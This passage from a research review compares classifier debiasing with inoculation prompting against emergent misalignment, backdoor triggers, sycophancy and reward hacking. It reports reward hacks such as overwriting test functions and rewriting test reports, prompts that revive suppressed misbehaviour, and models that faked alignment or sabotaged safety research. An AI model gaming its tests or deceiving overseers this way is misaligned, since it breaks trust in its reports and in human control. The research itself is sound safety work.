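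The toy model also needs a change for such traits. Training on Spanish answers determines how often the model speaks Spanish under the inoculation prompt, but training on insecure code does not determine how often it gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. Restoring the prompt therefore may not fully restore the trait. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* finds that part of the protection against emergent misalignment persists when the inoculation prompt is present.

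### Behavior behind a trigger

The dataset from Tan and colleagues that most resembles a debiasing problem has a trigger in half of its user messages. Training on it creates a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains the trigger. The trigger is a shortcut, except that it predicts a property of a long answer (that its code is insecure) instead of a label. The researchers compared five inoculation prompts and tested the models with the trigger present.

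| Content of the prompt | States the condition | Mentions malice | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious only when the exact trigger appears | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Malicious only when an unusual token appears | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| Unusual behavior only when an unusual token appears | Yes | No | Strong |
| Malicious | No | Yes | Weak |
| Being fine-tuned to have an unusual behavior | No | No | Weak |

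Stating the condition mattered more than naming the trait, since the third prompt worked without mentioning malice or code.

We can extend the toy model to see why. Suppose the trigger adds a term to the log-odds that starts at zero, and the trait appears in 98.2% of the data with the trigger and 1.8% of the data without it. As before, the default starts at −4 and the prompt's effect at 6. The table shows how often the trained model has the trait when the trigger is present but the inoculation prompt is not.

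| Prompt in training | Prompt's effect frozen | Prompt's effect learns as fast as the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Asks for the trait on every input | 11.9% | 73.1% |
| Asks for the trait only with the trigger | 11.9% | 4.7% |

The general prompt wrongly makes the trait likely in the half of the data without the trigger. If the prompt's effect is frozen, training can correct this only by lowering the default to −10, which outweighs the 8 that the trigger adds. If the effect can change, it falls from 6 to 3 and the default falls only to −7, which the trigger outweighs. A frozen absorber would therefore protect the model even if the absorber's effect didn't depend on the condition. The weak protection that Tan and colleagues observed suggests that the model partly learned to ignore the general prompt.

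### Mixed and clean data

An inoculation prompt can work even when it is true of only half the training data. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 7B on a mixture of 50% rigged and 50% correct solutions, with the same inoculation prompt on both. All three prompts they tried produced better results than the original model, and better results than ordinary training followed by a request for general solutions at test time. Tan and colleagues' conclusion that a more accurate description of the backdoor gave better protection would imply that such prompts should fail.

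The wording of the prompts explains only one of these successes. One prompt asked for code that passes the visible test, even if it isn't a general solution, and correct solutions also pass that test. The other two asked for code that fails on other inputs, but half of the answers work on those inputs too. With Mixtral, the researchers tried one prompt of this second type in a single run and saw a slight improvement over the original model.

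The missing trigger is a better explanation. Wichers and colleagues describe nothing in the coding problems that marked which ones had rigged solutions, so the model could learn only an overall rate. In the toy model, ordinary training on such a mixture gives a default rate of 50%. A general prompt with an effect of 6 lowers it to below 1%, whether or not that effect can change. A constant shift can account for how common a trait is, but not for how the trait depends on the input. The tests differed in the same way, since Tan and colleagues tested with the trigger present, where the data always show insecure code, while Wichers and colleagues tested on ordinary problems.

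*Don't Inoculate Everything* supports this account. Its clean and flawed answers respond to the same requests, so the requests don't predict which type will follow. In the replacement test described earlier, the trait stayed rare under other prompts even when half of the answers under the inoculation prompt were clean, though the clean answers with ordinary prompts may have kept it rare. But in another comparison, where every example had the inoculation prompt, raising the clean share from 5% to 25% reduced the unwanted trait and preserved more of the desired one.

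Conditionalization could also have contributed to Wichers and colleagues' result. The prompt was the same in every training example and absent from the test, and the 50% runs had no irrelevant prompt as a control. The toy calculation may also assume too strong a prompt, because none of these prompts elicited rigged code from Qwen 2 before training. A more direct test would add a token to every problem with a rigged solution. If the trigger is what matters, the general prompts should protect much less when the token is present.

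Wichers and colleagues also used inoculation prompts on data with no unwanted trait. Performance did not fall significantly in any setting, but results were mixed on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys precise instructions. Inoculation did not change the IFEval score after training on correct code, but lowered it after training on polite Reddit replies.

The toy model predicts some loss, because clean answers contradict the prompt and the prompt's effect falls from 6 to 3. The prompt templates may explain why only the Reddit model got worse. In the coding data, the inoculation prompt came with a request to solve the problem, which the correct answers still followed. In the Reddit data, "Write a very mean and disrespectful response to this post:" was the only instruction, and every polite reply disobeyed it. A frozen bias-only model avoids this risk because the main model never has to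 disregard an instruction.

### Sycophancy has features of both

Shortcuts and traits differ partly in degree. Clark and colleagues' reading comprehension models already do more than choose among three labels. They choose the first and last words of an answer from a passage, with a separate bias-only prediction for each. A language model also chooses each token, so a developer could in principle combine it with a biased language model token by token.

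Sycophancy fits both definitions. Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B Instruct on 1,000 questions in which the user proposes a greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two others exactly. For example, the user suggests 32 for 192 and 160 and asks if this is right. In training, the user is always right, and the answer always praises and agrees. Agreement is a trait of the answer, and the user's number is an input feature that predicts the correct result in training but not in general. A developer could build a bias-only model that repeats that number.

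Most prompts that said the user was right, or asked the model to act as if the user were, reduced agreement with wrong answers, including on other tasks. Most slightly lowered accuracy on the original task but raised it on a related task involving remainders.

The reduction in agreement does not show that the model learned to correct the user. Wichers and colleagues measured accuracy on questions where the user proposed no answer, so a model could agree less often and answer accurately without ever correcting anyone. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) tests for correction on a version of the task rebuilt to prevent shortcut learning. In that test, inoculation rarely led the model to reject the user's false claim and give the right answer.

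In a classifier, probability taken from one label must go to the few others, and the main model learns which of them is right from counterexamples, the items where a shortcut fails. A language model that stops agreeing can change the subject, hedge or give another wrong number. Training data in which the user is never wrong contain no corrections, and prompting the model to agree doesn't supply any. Wichers and colleagues included corrections in the data for one of their comparison models, and these correspond to the classifier's counterexamples.

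## What stays in the model after the expert or prompt is removed

Agreement rates and HANS scores measure a model's test behavior, not what it has stored. If removing the absorber also removes the pattern, as premise 3 claims, the pattern should be missing from the model's internal activations as well as its answers. Researchers have found traces of the pattern in both debiased classifiers and inoculated language models.

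### Reading a shortcut out of a debiased classifier

Mendelson and Belinkov studied classifiers in 2021 by probing, which means training a small classifier to predict a property of an input from another model's activations. They trained BERT on natural language inference data with and without debiasing, then removed the output layer that chooses a label. The remaining layers turn each sentence pair into a list of numbers. A linear probe was trained to predict from these numbers alone whether the pair had a certain shortcut feature, such as a hypothesis whose words all occur in the premise. Half of the pairs had the feature, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

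Accuracy does not show how hard the probe had to work, so they also measured compression. Imagine sending someone the yes-or-no answer for every pair, when the receiver already has the lists of numbers. Without a probe, each answer costs one bit. With a probe, both sides can train it on the answers sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next ones more briefly. Then

compression = bits needed without the probe / bits needed with the probe

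A compression of 1 means that the activations do not help predict the feature. At a compression of 3.2, each answer takes about 0.31 bits to encode, and at 4.8 it takes about 0.21 bits. Compression is high when a probe can learn to predict the feature accurately from few examples.

The table shows the results for word overlap in models trained on MNLI. The last column gives accuracy on the HANS pairs where word overlap wrongly suggests entailment. All three debiased models used TinyBERT, a very small language model, as the bias-only model.

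| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT with random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| BERT before inference training | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, bias-only model trained first | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Product of experts, both trained together | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss, bias-only model trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |

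The debiased models relied less on word overlap, but a probe could extract it from them more easily. The rise in compression from 3.2 to 4.8 comes from debiased focal loss, a method related to product-of-experts debiasing. It multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p_b)^γ, where p_b is the probability the bias-only model assigns to the correct label and γ controls how sharply the weight falls as p_b rises. Product-of-experts training raised compression less. The HANS scores are also noisy, with a standard deviation of almost 19 points across five runs of ordinary training.

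The pattern held fairly widely. Mendelson and Belinkov correlated each method's gain in accuracy with its gain in compression across seven combinations of dataset and shortcut. Six correlations were positive, from 0.29 to 0.76, though each rests on only six to eight models. The correlation for negation in MNLI was −0.26, and compression rose slightly there even in some models whose accuracy did not improve. On SNLI, two methods improved accuracy on HANS without making overlap easier to read from the model. Some increases in compression were also small. For negation words in FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, compression was 2.97 with ordinary training and 3.00 to 3.12 with the product of experts.

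### Why debiasing might make a shortcut easier to read

Mendelson and Belinkov provide two clues about the mechanism, though they do not test one. Debiased models were not noticeably better at representing nine other properties, such as tense and sentence length, so the change was not a general improvement in what the models encode. Compression also rose as they increased γ from 1 to 4.

The arithmetic of the focal loss may explain the second result. In the earlier example, 80% of hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, and the bias-only model's probabilities match the data. The table shows the share of the total weight that these contradictions receive.

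| γ | Weight on contradictions among hypotheses with "not" |
|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 80% |
| 1 | 47% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 1% |

At one third, "not" would give the main model no information about the label. With γ at 2 or more, the word becomes evidence against contradiction, so training rewards the main model for detecting it and predicting the opposite of what the shortcut suggests. A well-calibrated product of experts does not create this incentive, because the average push from "not" is zero.

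This would explain why the product raised compression less than the focal loss did when both used TinyBERT. It can't be the whole explanation, because both methods reached 4.0 when the bias-only model used hand-built overlap features. A classifier may also need to detect word overlap for a good reason, such as identifying inputs whose word order needs careful checking.

Later work confirms the finding but also shows that debiasing doesn't always have this effect. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) repeated the probing on MNLI, SNLI and FEVER. Every existing debiasing method it tested made shortcuts easier to extract than ordinary training did. Its own method, DCT, which acts on the model's features rather than only on its predictions, gave the lowest compression for several shortcuts, meaning they were the hardest to extract.

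### Prompts that bring a trait back

An ordinary prompt can be enough to reveal what remains in an inoculated language model, without a probe. Tan and colleagues tried various system prompts on the GPT-4.1 models they had trained on insecure code under the malicious-assistant prompt. The models still behaved well when told to be helpful, honest and harmless. They became misaligned again when told that they were malicious or evil, which is not very surprising given those prompts. But "You write insecure code." also brought back some of the broad misalignment, as did the secure-code prompt mentioned earlier. Tan and colleagues therefore distinguish inoculation from unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge or a tendency from a model.

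*Conditional misalignment* added the controls needed to interpret such results. It repeated the training with eight random seeds and tested the models under a range of system prompts, alongside the original GPT-4.1 and versions trained on secure code. The inoculated models gave misaligned answers when prompted to seek truth or to answer directly and honestly, and gave especially many when encouraged to be blunt and politically incorrect. The controls did not give misaligned answers under the same prompts, so the inoculated models were not just following instructions.

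The experiments with the Hitler data show that these triggers can be unpredictable. Without inoculation, models identified themselves as Hitler in 31% of answers when asked their name. Inoculation with the roleplay prompt about an unexpected character brought the rate close to zero in most runs, but restoring the prompt raised it to nearly 100%, far above the original 31%. The persona also returned at substantial rates when the model was told never to adopt an unexpected character. A request to be funny when roleplaying had no effect on some models but triggered the persona in up to 90% of answers from others, although the models differed only in their random seed. By contrast, after inoculation with the prompt about a famous twentieth-century person, only very similar prompts revived the persona.

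Innocent explanations in the training data leave triggers too, including the educational purpose that had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* found that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with this explanation gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test question also mentioned a class, while models trained on secure code almost never did. The rate for GPT-4o models trained on the same insecure code was only 0.3%.

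This can happen without an absorber. The same paper mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and used no inoculation prompt. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under standard conditions. When the prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was 25%. *Conditional misalignment* suggests that training can reduce its loss by changing the model's overall tendencies (*d* in the toy model) or by tying new tendencies to features of the context (*a*). Inoculation and data mixing both limit the change in overall tendencies, but they don't prevent the model from learning context-dependent ones.

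If so, the model should have less to tie to the context when the prompt already makes the training answers likely. *Conditional misalignment* tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. GPT-4.1 learned either from its own answers, written under the inoculation prompt, or from answers by another model, Qwen3-32B. With the prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. After training on its own answers, it also no longer responded to prompts that resembled or contradicted the original. The benefit was also large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but did not appear for Qwen3-32B.

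Including the model's written reasoning in the training answers also helped, lowering the rate under the restored prompt from 18.4% to 3.1% in DeepSeek-V3.1. Deleting the reasoning but keeping the markers around it still lowered the rate to 6.3%, so much of the benefit may come from the format.

### Predicting which prompts will work

Prompts with opposite meanings can both be triggers, so wording is a poor guide to the risk. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compared wording with the model's internal state. For each test prompt, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the answer, then measured how closely the direction of these activations matched that of the average activations from the inoculated training examples. They measured behavior on a different set of questions.

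In the misalignment experiments, the inoculated 7-billion-parameter Qwen models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% under the inoculation prompt. The table shows how well each kind of similarity predicted the ranking of prompts by how strongly they revived the behavior.

| Suppressed behavior | Model | Correlation with internal state | Correlation with wording |
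|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The values for capitals are probably negative because the test set included prompts that discouraged capitals. Such a prompt is worded like the inoculation prompt but may have the opposite effect on the model.

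The comparison somewhat favors internal states, because the researchers chose the layer with the highest correlation and had no such choice when measuring wording. The prompts also included direct requests for bad advice, and they correlated similarity with the total rate of misaligned answers, without subtracting the original model's rate under the same prompt. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect ordinary instruction-following. Comparing internal states could still help developers choose which prompts to test first.

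### An invented word as the trigger

Ordinary words are close in meaning to many others, so developers might instead tie the unwanted behavior to a word that no user would type. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tried this with a new token that had no meaning at first. Before the final training stages, the researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave in a special mode named by the token and behave well elsewhere. They then trained the model on risky advice, with system prompts that placed it in this mode. A developer could block the token, which would in principle make the behavior inaccessible.

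The table gives the share of misaligned answers after this training. None of the test prompts contained the token.

| Test prompt | Risky-advice questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Assistant in "sandbox" mode | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Assistant in "simulation" mode | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Assistant in "quarantine" mode | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary assistant, model without the special documents | 0.49 | 0.41 |

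The word "quarantine" was enough to undo all of the protection on risky-advice questions and most of it on the others. This may be because the documents had to explain the new token in ordinary words, which linked it to ordinary ideas about isolation and testing. In related models trained by reinforcement learning, replacing the token with English synonyms often brought back the behavior, as did negating the prompt.

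### Why the leftovers matter more in a language model

A debiased classifier and an inoculated language model can both retain what training was supposed to keep out, but the consequences differ. The classifier's output layer is fixed and chooses among a few labels. If this layer does not use the information about word overlap, that information has no effect, whatever sentences a user enters. For it to have an effect, someone would have to train a new output layer on data that rewards the shortcut, which could happen if a team reused a debiased model for a related task. Mendelson and Belinkov's results suggest that such a layer could pick up the shortcut quickly, since the probe is itself a new output layer.

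A language model's output already depends on everything in its context, so later text can influence it without a new layer. The inoculation prompt entered the model as text, and anything that users, documents and other programs supply enters the same way, even after the prompt is deleted. By contrast, input text can't restore a deleted bias-only model, because that model acted on the label probabilities rather than on the input. Adapters also act outside the text, which fits Riché and colleagues' finding that they leave fewer unexpected triggers.

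Premise 3 is therefore only partly true of either method, but its failure is much more serious for inoculation prompting. While a debiased classifier is mostly safe to use as it is if it does well on varied pairs where the shortcut fails, an inoculated model that does well under a neutral prompt may still fail under another harmless prompt.

### Stratified inoculation prompting

*Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes stratified inoculation prompting as a remedy for these triggers. This five-step method, mentioned earlier, pairs clean examples with other prompts.

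1. Select examples that almost certainly lack the unwanted trait. In the main experiments, these made up 5% of the data.
2. Repeat them until they fill 25% of the training positions.
3. Pair them with varied prompts that do not ask for the unwanted trait.
4. Give the inoculation prompt to all other examples, including doubtful ones.
5. Leave out all of these prompts when people use the model.

Step 3 uses four kinds of prompts about equally often: ordinary assistant prompts, unrelated statements (such as a fact about honey), requests for the opposite behavior (such as careful financial guidance), and explicit instructions not to follow the inoculation prompt. The last two kinds address the problem of opposite prompts acting as triggers, because they pair such prompts with good answers.

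The experiments tested the method in six setups and measured leakage, the average score for the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that do not request it, including negations and prompts that share words with the inoculation prompt. All scores run from 0 to 100. The standard and stratified versions had the same clean examples available, but only the stratified version repeated them.

| Desired trait | Unwanted trait | Leakage, standard → stratified | Leakage, all data clean | Desired trait, standard → stratified |
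|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing itself | Sycophancy | 50.7 → 25.3 | 21.2 | 93.6 → 95.4 |
| French | Capital letters | 31.1 → 5.2 | 2.7 | 52.9 → 71.2 |
| Stating its confidence | Poetic style | 21.0 → 14.1 | 17.1 | 67.9 → 81.0 |
| Historical context | Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 → 31.6 | 30.1 | 76.7 → 83.0 |
| Technical terms | Harmful financial advice | 79.1 → 28.6 | 3.9 | 87.9 → 80.1 |
| Conditional advice | Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 → 29.7 | 19.7 | 82.9 → 90.2 |

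*Don't Inoculate Everything* reports that leakage fell in every setup by more than chance would explain. The desired trait became stronger in five setups, although two of these gains could be noise, and weaker in the financial one. Emergent misalignment also fell in the three harmful-advice setups, from 28.5% to 12.6% for finance, from 11.0% to 2.1% for sports and from 29.3% to 10.6% for medicine. The financial result is less certain because only 36% of the stratified model's answers were coherent enough to count, compared with half of the standard model's.

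Repeating the clean examples does not explain all the improvement. When the researchers repeated them just as often but gave every example the inoculation prompt, the model leaked more and kept less of the desired trait. Varied prompts also reduced leakage more, on average, than a single ordinary prompt did.

In a harder comparison, the researchers discarded the flawed data and trained models on the clean 5% alone, repeating it for as many steps as in the stratified method. On a scale where 100% is the result of training on a full set of clean data, these models kept 91% of the desired trait, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation. They leaked 5% as much as models given ordinary training on flawed data, compared with 12% for stratified inoculation. But in the financial setup, 287 of their 600 answers were too garbled to score, probably from too much repetition. The flawed examples thus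 seem useful mainly for teaching the desired trait and adding variety, and they still cause some leakage.

The method depends on sorting flawed answers from clean ones accurately. Leakage rose substantially when flawed answers were misplaced in the clean group, but changed little in the replacement test described earlier, where clean answers received the inoculation prompt. It is therefore safer for developers to treat doubtful examples as flawed. The experiments used random sorting errors, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the subtlest flaws.

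Stratified inoculation narrows the set of triggers without removing the original one. In the French setup, the model still scored 90.6 for capitals under the exact inoculation prompt, but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals. Capitals had become so closely tied to one sentence that the model often failed to produce them when users asked in other words. This would be useful if the behavior were giving dangerous advice, but it is a drawback for formatting.

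An extension of the method also restricts the original trigger, by adding a password to the inoculation prompt on flawed examples and training on clean answers when the password is wrong or absent. The correct password brought out the unwanted trait much more strongly than any altered or incorrect one. Developers could delete the password from users' messages, which would give them some of the control they have over a bias-only model. But the researchers did not search systematically for prompts that get around the password.

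## What changes with large models and reinforcement learning

The classifiers that Mendelson and Belinkov probed are much smaller than the models that developers inoculate. BERT's base version has about 110 million parameters, while inoculation experiments have used models with about 2 billion to at least 550 billion. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic has also inoculated commercial models, using the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

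The newer models are larger, know far more before the training in question begins, and often learn from answers they wrote themselves. The last difference weakens the analogy most.

### Model size and prior knowledge

Few experiments vary only the model's size. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and found the same pattern in both. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* tested Nemotron 3 models with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters. Its documents about a quarantine token had no consistent benefit at 30 billion and a clear one at 120 billion. At 550 billion, they reduced misalignment on unrelated questions but not noticeably on risky-advice questions. However, the researchers had tuned the amount and type of documents only for the 120-billion model, so the result may reflect the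 tuning more than the size. The result also concerns a learned token, not an ordinary inoculation prompt.

Nobody seems to have run such a sweep for ordinary prompts. The closest is Tan and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4.1 with GPT-4.1 mini, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. Other studies use large models but weren't designed to test the effect of size. Riché and colleagues' models range from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but each setup has its own pair of traits, so size and task vary together.

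Prior knowledge is easier to isolate, because researchers can change what a model has read without changing its size. In the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model, training on the quarantine documents more than halved the share of misaligned answers to risky-advice questions. In a separate series of runs, 10 million tokens of documents had little effect. The rate of misaligned answers was lowest, at 0.26, with 300 million tokens, and was higher, at 0.38, with 1.8 billion. One possible reason is that every document describes misbehavior while restricting it to a special mode, and with enough repetition the description may affect the model more than the restriction does.

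An inoculation prompt works only through what the model already knows. Product-of-experts debiasing does not need the main model to have any prior knowledge, although BERT does have some. The bias-only model would work the same way if the main model started from random weights.

Prior knowledge also makes the unwanted pattern more dangerous. A classifier that learns to link "not" with contradiction makes mistakes on sentence pairs with "not", but a language model that learns to cheat on coding tests may start to deceive people in unrelated conversations, presumably because its pretraining text links cheating with bad character.

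### Product-of-experts training for reward models

Some researchers have applied product-of-experts debiasing to larger models, which narrows the gap in size. They debias the reward model, which scores answers so that a language model can be trained to earn high scores. A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. People often prefer the longer answer, so the reward model learns to use length as a shortcut, and the language model then learns to write needlessly long answers.

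Choosing between two answers is a two-label problem, so the earlier mathematics applies. If the main model gives the answers scores m₁ and m₂ and the bias expert gives them b₁ and b₂, the product predicts that people prefer the first with probability

σ((m₁ − m₂) + (b₁ − b₂))

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose the main model is still indifferent and the bias expert favors the longer answer by 2. If people did prefer the longer answer, the push on the main model is 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5. If they preferred the shorter one, it is 0.88.

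Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, jointly trained a 7-billion-parameter main model and a 560-million-parameter bias expert. Their formula differs slightly because it applies the softmax before comparing the two answers. They relied on the bias expert's small size and faster learning, and added random noise to its input to obscure the meaning of the words, rather than telling it to look at length. They discarded the bias expert before training the language model itself.

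| Model built on Alpaca data | Average answer length, first test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on rewards | 513 | 532 |
| Trained on an ordinary reward model | 689 | 721 |
| Trained on the debiased reward model | 586 | 617 |

Training with the debiased reward model prevented a little over half of the growth in length. Human judges gave the resulting answers a win rate of 57% against those from ordinary training, counting ties as half a win. In the reward models themselves, debiasing lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.39 to 0.24 with one base model, BLOOMZ, but only from 0.26 to 0.24 with the other, LLaMA.

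It is also doubtful that the bias expert learned only about length. When Shen and colleagues scaled BLOOMZ up from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the main model's accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 57.1% to 67.5%. The bias expert's rose from 56.4% to 66.7% and was never more than a point lower than the main model's. An expert that measured only length should not improve this much with scale. It had probably learned much of the real task, which restricting a bias expert's input is meant to prevent.

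Zhao, Cai and Zhu (2025) model the bias more explicitly in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*. They first train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small model to the curve relating length to reward, and use that curve to correct the reward model.

Two other methods apply a similar idea to the model that writes the answers. *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation* (2024) trains an expert on hate speech so that it exposes the toxic words a language model might choose next. But this expert filters words during generation and isn't meant to prevent the main model from learning something. The preference training that Bhalla and colleagues used comes closer. It compares pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and the inoculation prompt roughly takes the place of the bias expert.

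Debiasing a reward model also avoids a problem with inoculation in reinforcement learning, which is that the inoculation prompt can influence the answers the model writes during training. Shen and colleagues discard their bias expert before the language model starts writing answers, so the expert can't influence them.

### When the model writes its own training data

In supervised training, the answers are fixed in advance, and a bias-only model changes only how much a classifier learns from each example. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An inoculation prompt that is present while the model writes therefore changes the answers it is trained on.

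Suppose the problems are so hard that only reward hacks earn a reward, and let p be the share of answers that hack under the training prompt. If every answer in a supervised dataset hacks, the push on the log-odds of hacking is 1 − p, as before. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, which rewards each answer relative to the average, the expected push is p times that, or p(1 − p).

| Answers that hack under the training prompt | Push in supervised training | Push in reinforcement learning |
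|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In supervised training, a prompt that elicits more hacking always weakens the push that training gives the model toward hacking. In reinforcement learning, such a prompt first makes this push much stronger, because the model can't learn from a hack it never tries. The push weakens only when the prompt already elicits hacking in most answers.

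Whether the prompt helps therefore depends on whether the model would have discovered the hack without it. In the toy model from earlier, the default rate of hacking starts at 1.8%. If the model would have discovered the hack anyway, ordinary training raises this rate to 98.2%, while training with a prompt that has a frozen effect of 6 raises it only to 11.9%. If the model would never have found the hack, the same prompt raises the default rate from 1.8% to 11.9%.

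Models often discover a hack during training, at least when the hack is easy. *Steering RL Training* gave Qwen3-4B programming problems in which its code could overwrite the function that tested it. Before training, the model did this in 0.09% of answers. In every run without protection, the model found the hack within about 100 steps, and the trained models used it 79% of the time. Inoculation prompting gave only modest protection, results varied widely between runs, and the models lost some coding ability.

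The loss of ability is another difference from the supervised experiments. In Tan and colleagues' data, every Spanish answer was also written in capital letters, as the model was supposed to learn to do. But a program that overwrites its own test can pass without solving the problem, so a model that hacks constantly has few correct solutions to learn from. Inoculation can stop the hack from spreading to other prompts, but it can't supply the skill the model would have learned by solving the problems honestly.

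In that study, the method closest to product-of-experts debiasing is a monitor that flags hacks and removes them from the training update, rather than inoculation. The removed hacks contribute no gradient. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues describe the same limiting case for a classifier, where an example contributes no gradient once the bias-only model predicts its label with certainty. With a perfect monitor, removal kept hacking to 0.9%, and the models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Penalizing each flagged hack did slightly better, with almost no hacking. But when the monitor was right only 90% of the time, the penalty still left hacking at 15% on average, because one of the three runs learned the hack.

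### Anthropic's experiments with five prompts

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) describes the best-known use of inoculation in reinforcement learning. The experiments ran in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its own models. A model could cheat by returning an object that evaluates as equal to anything it is compared with, by ending the program before any test runs, or by rewriting the test report to show that everything passed. The model learned about these hacks from hints in its prompt or from synthetic documents added to its earlier training.

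Once the models had learned to hack, they also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three countermeasures that worked: preventing the hacks, varied safety training based on human feedback, and inoculation prompting. According to Riché and colleagues, inoculation reduced misalignment by 75–90%. The inoculated models still hacked in the coding tasks, so the prompt weakened the connection between hacking and broader misbehavior.

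The researchers compared five additions to the system prompt. One asked the model not to hack, one called hacking misaligned, one was neutral, one said that hacking was acceptable, and one asked for it. The last two protected against misalignment. According to *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a model told not to hack took longer to learn to hack but ended up more misaligned.

That post could not reproduce the harmful effect of prohibition through supervised training on fixed answers. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning and supervised training produce different hacks. A model that hacks during reinforcement learning after being told not to has disobeyed, and its written reasoning may show this. The answers in a fixed dataset stay the same whatever the prompt forbids. The two kinds of training also use different loss functions, so this explanation remains untested.

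### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers outside Anthropic do not have its models or environments, and their results are mixed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports the clearest success, from training Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Without inoculation, the models that learned to hack became more misaligned in simulated conversations and in two scenarios that gave them an incentive to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. When the prompt added that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never had.

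In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to hack, but misalignment followed only in some runs and on some tests. Size had no consistent effect here either. Among the most misaligned Olmo models, the 32-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 7-billion one when they learned about the hacks from prompts (6.4% against 4.3%), but lower when they learned from documents (6.3% against 12.8%).

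Golechha and colleagues tested Anthropic's five additions on the smaller Olmo model, with one run each. The model learned to hack under all of them, and fastest under those that encouraged hacking, as the calculation above would predict. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, inoculated models had the highest rates. This seems to contradict Anthropic's result, but the researchers agree that the low rates and wide error bars make the comparison hard to interpret.

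Other results measure the unwanted behavior itself rather than its side effects. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters hacked almost every time when the prompt ended with "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly," and almost never without that sentence. The difference is much clearer than in the Qwen3-4B experiment, but the comparison can't show how much of it is conditionalization.

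*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* rewarded its 120-billion-parameter model for giving dangerous advice. Without protection, nearly all the model's answers became misaligned, even on unrelated questions. Inoculation prompting prevented most of this misalignment on average, but it still spread to the neutral prompt in at least one run.

In a second environment, the model also earned rewards for following precise formatting instructions. Models that relied on the quarantine token became more misaligned when a question came with such instructions, but inoculated models barely changed. The researchers suggest that the inoculation prompt had already absorbed the links between misbehavior and the visible context, leaving few to form with the format. If so, a prompt can absorb one context-dependent pattern before another forms, much as a bias-only model captures a shortcut before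 the main model learns it.

### Recontextualization

Azarbal and colleagues (2025) proposed recontextualization, a way to avoid encouraging hacks during exploration. As *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes it, the model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. Ordinary inoculation in reinforcement learning uses the permissive prompt for both steps. Wichers and colleagues, who studied only supervised training, cite Azarbal and colleagues' work as evidence that applying such prompts during reinforcement learning can reduce reward hacking.

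This restores part of the analogy with debiasing, because the permissive prompt no longer directly affects which answers the model writes. But the separation is incomplete. The same weights write the next batch of answers, so anything the model learns under the permissive prompt can still affect what it writes under the discouraging one. That can change the data the model trains on next, whereas a classifier's training set stays fixed as the classifier learns.

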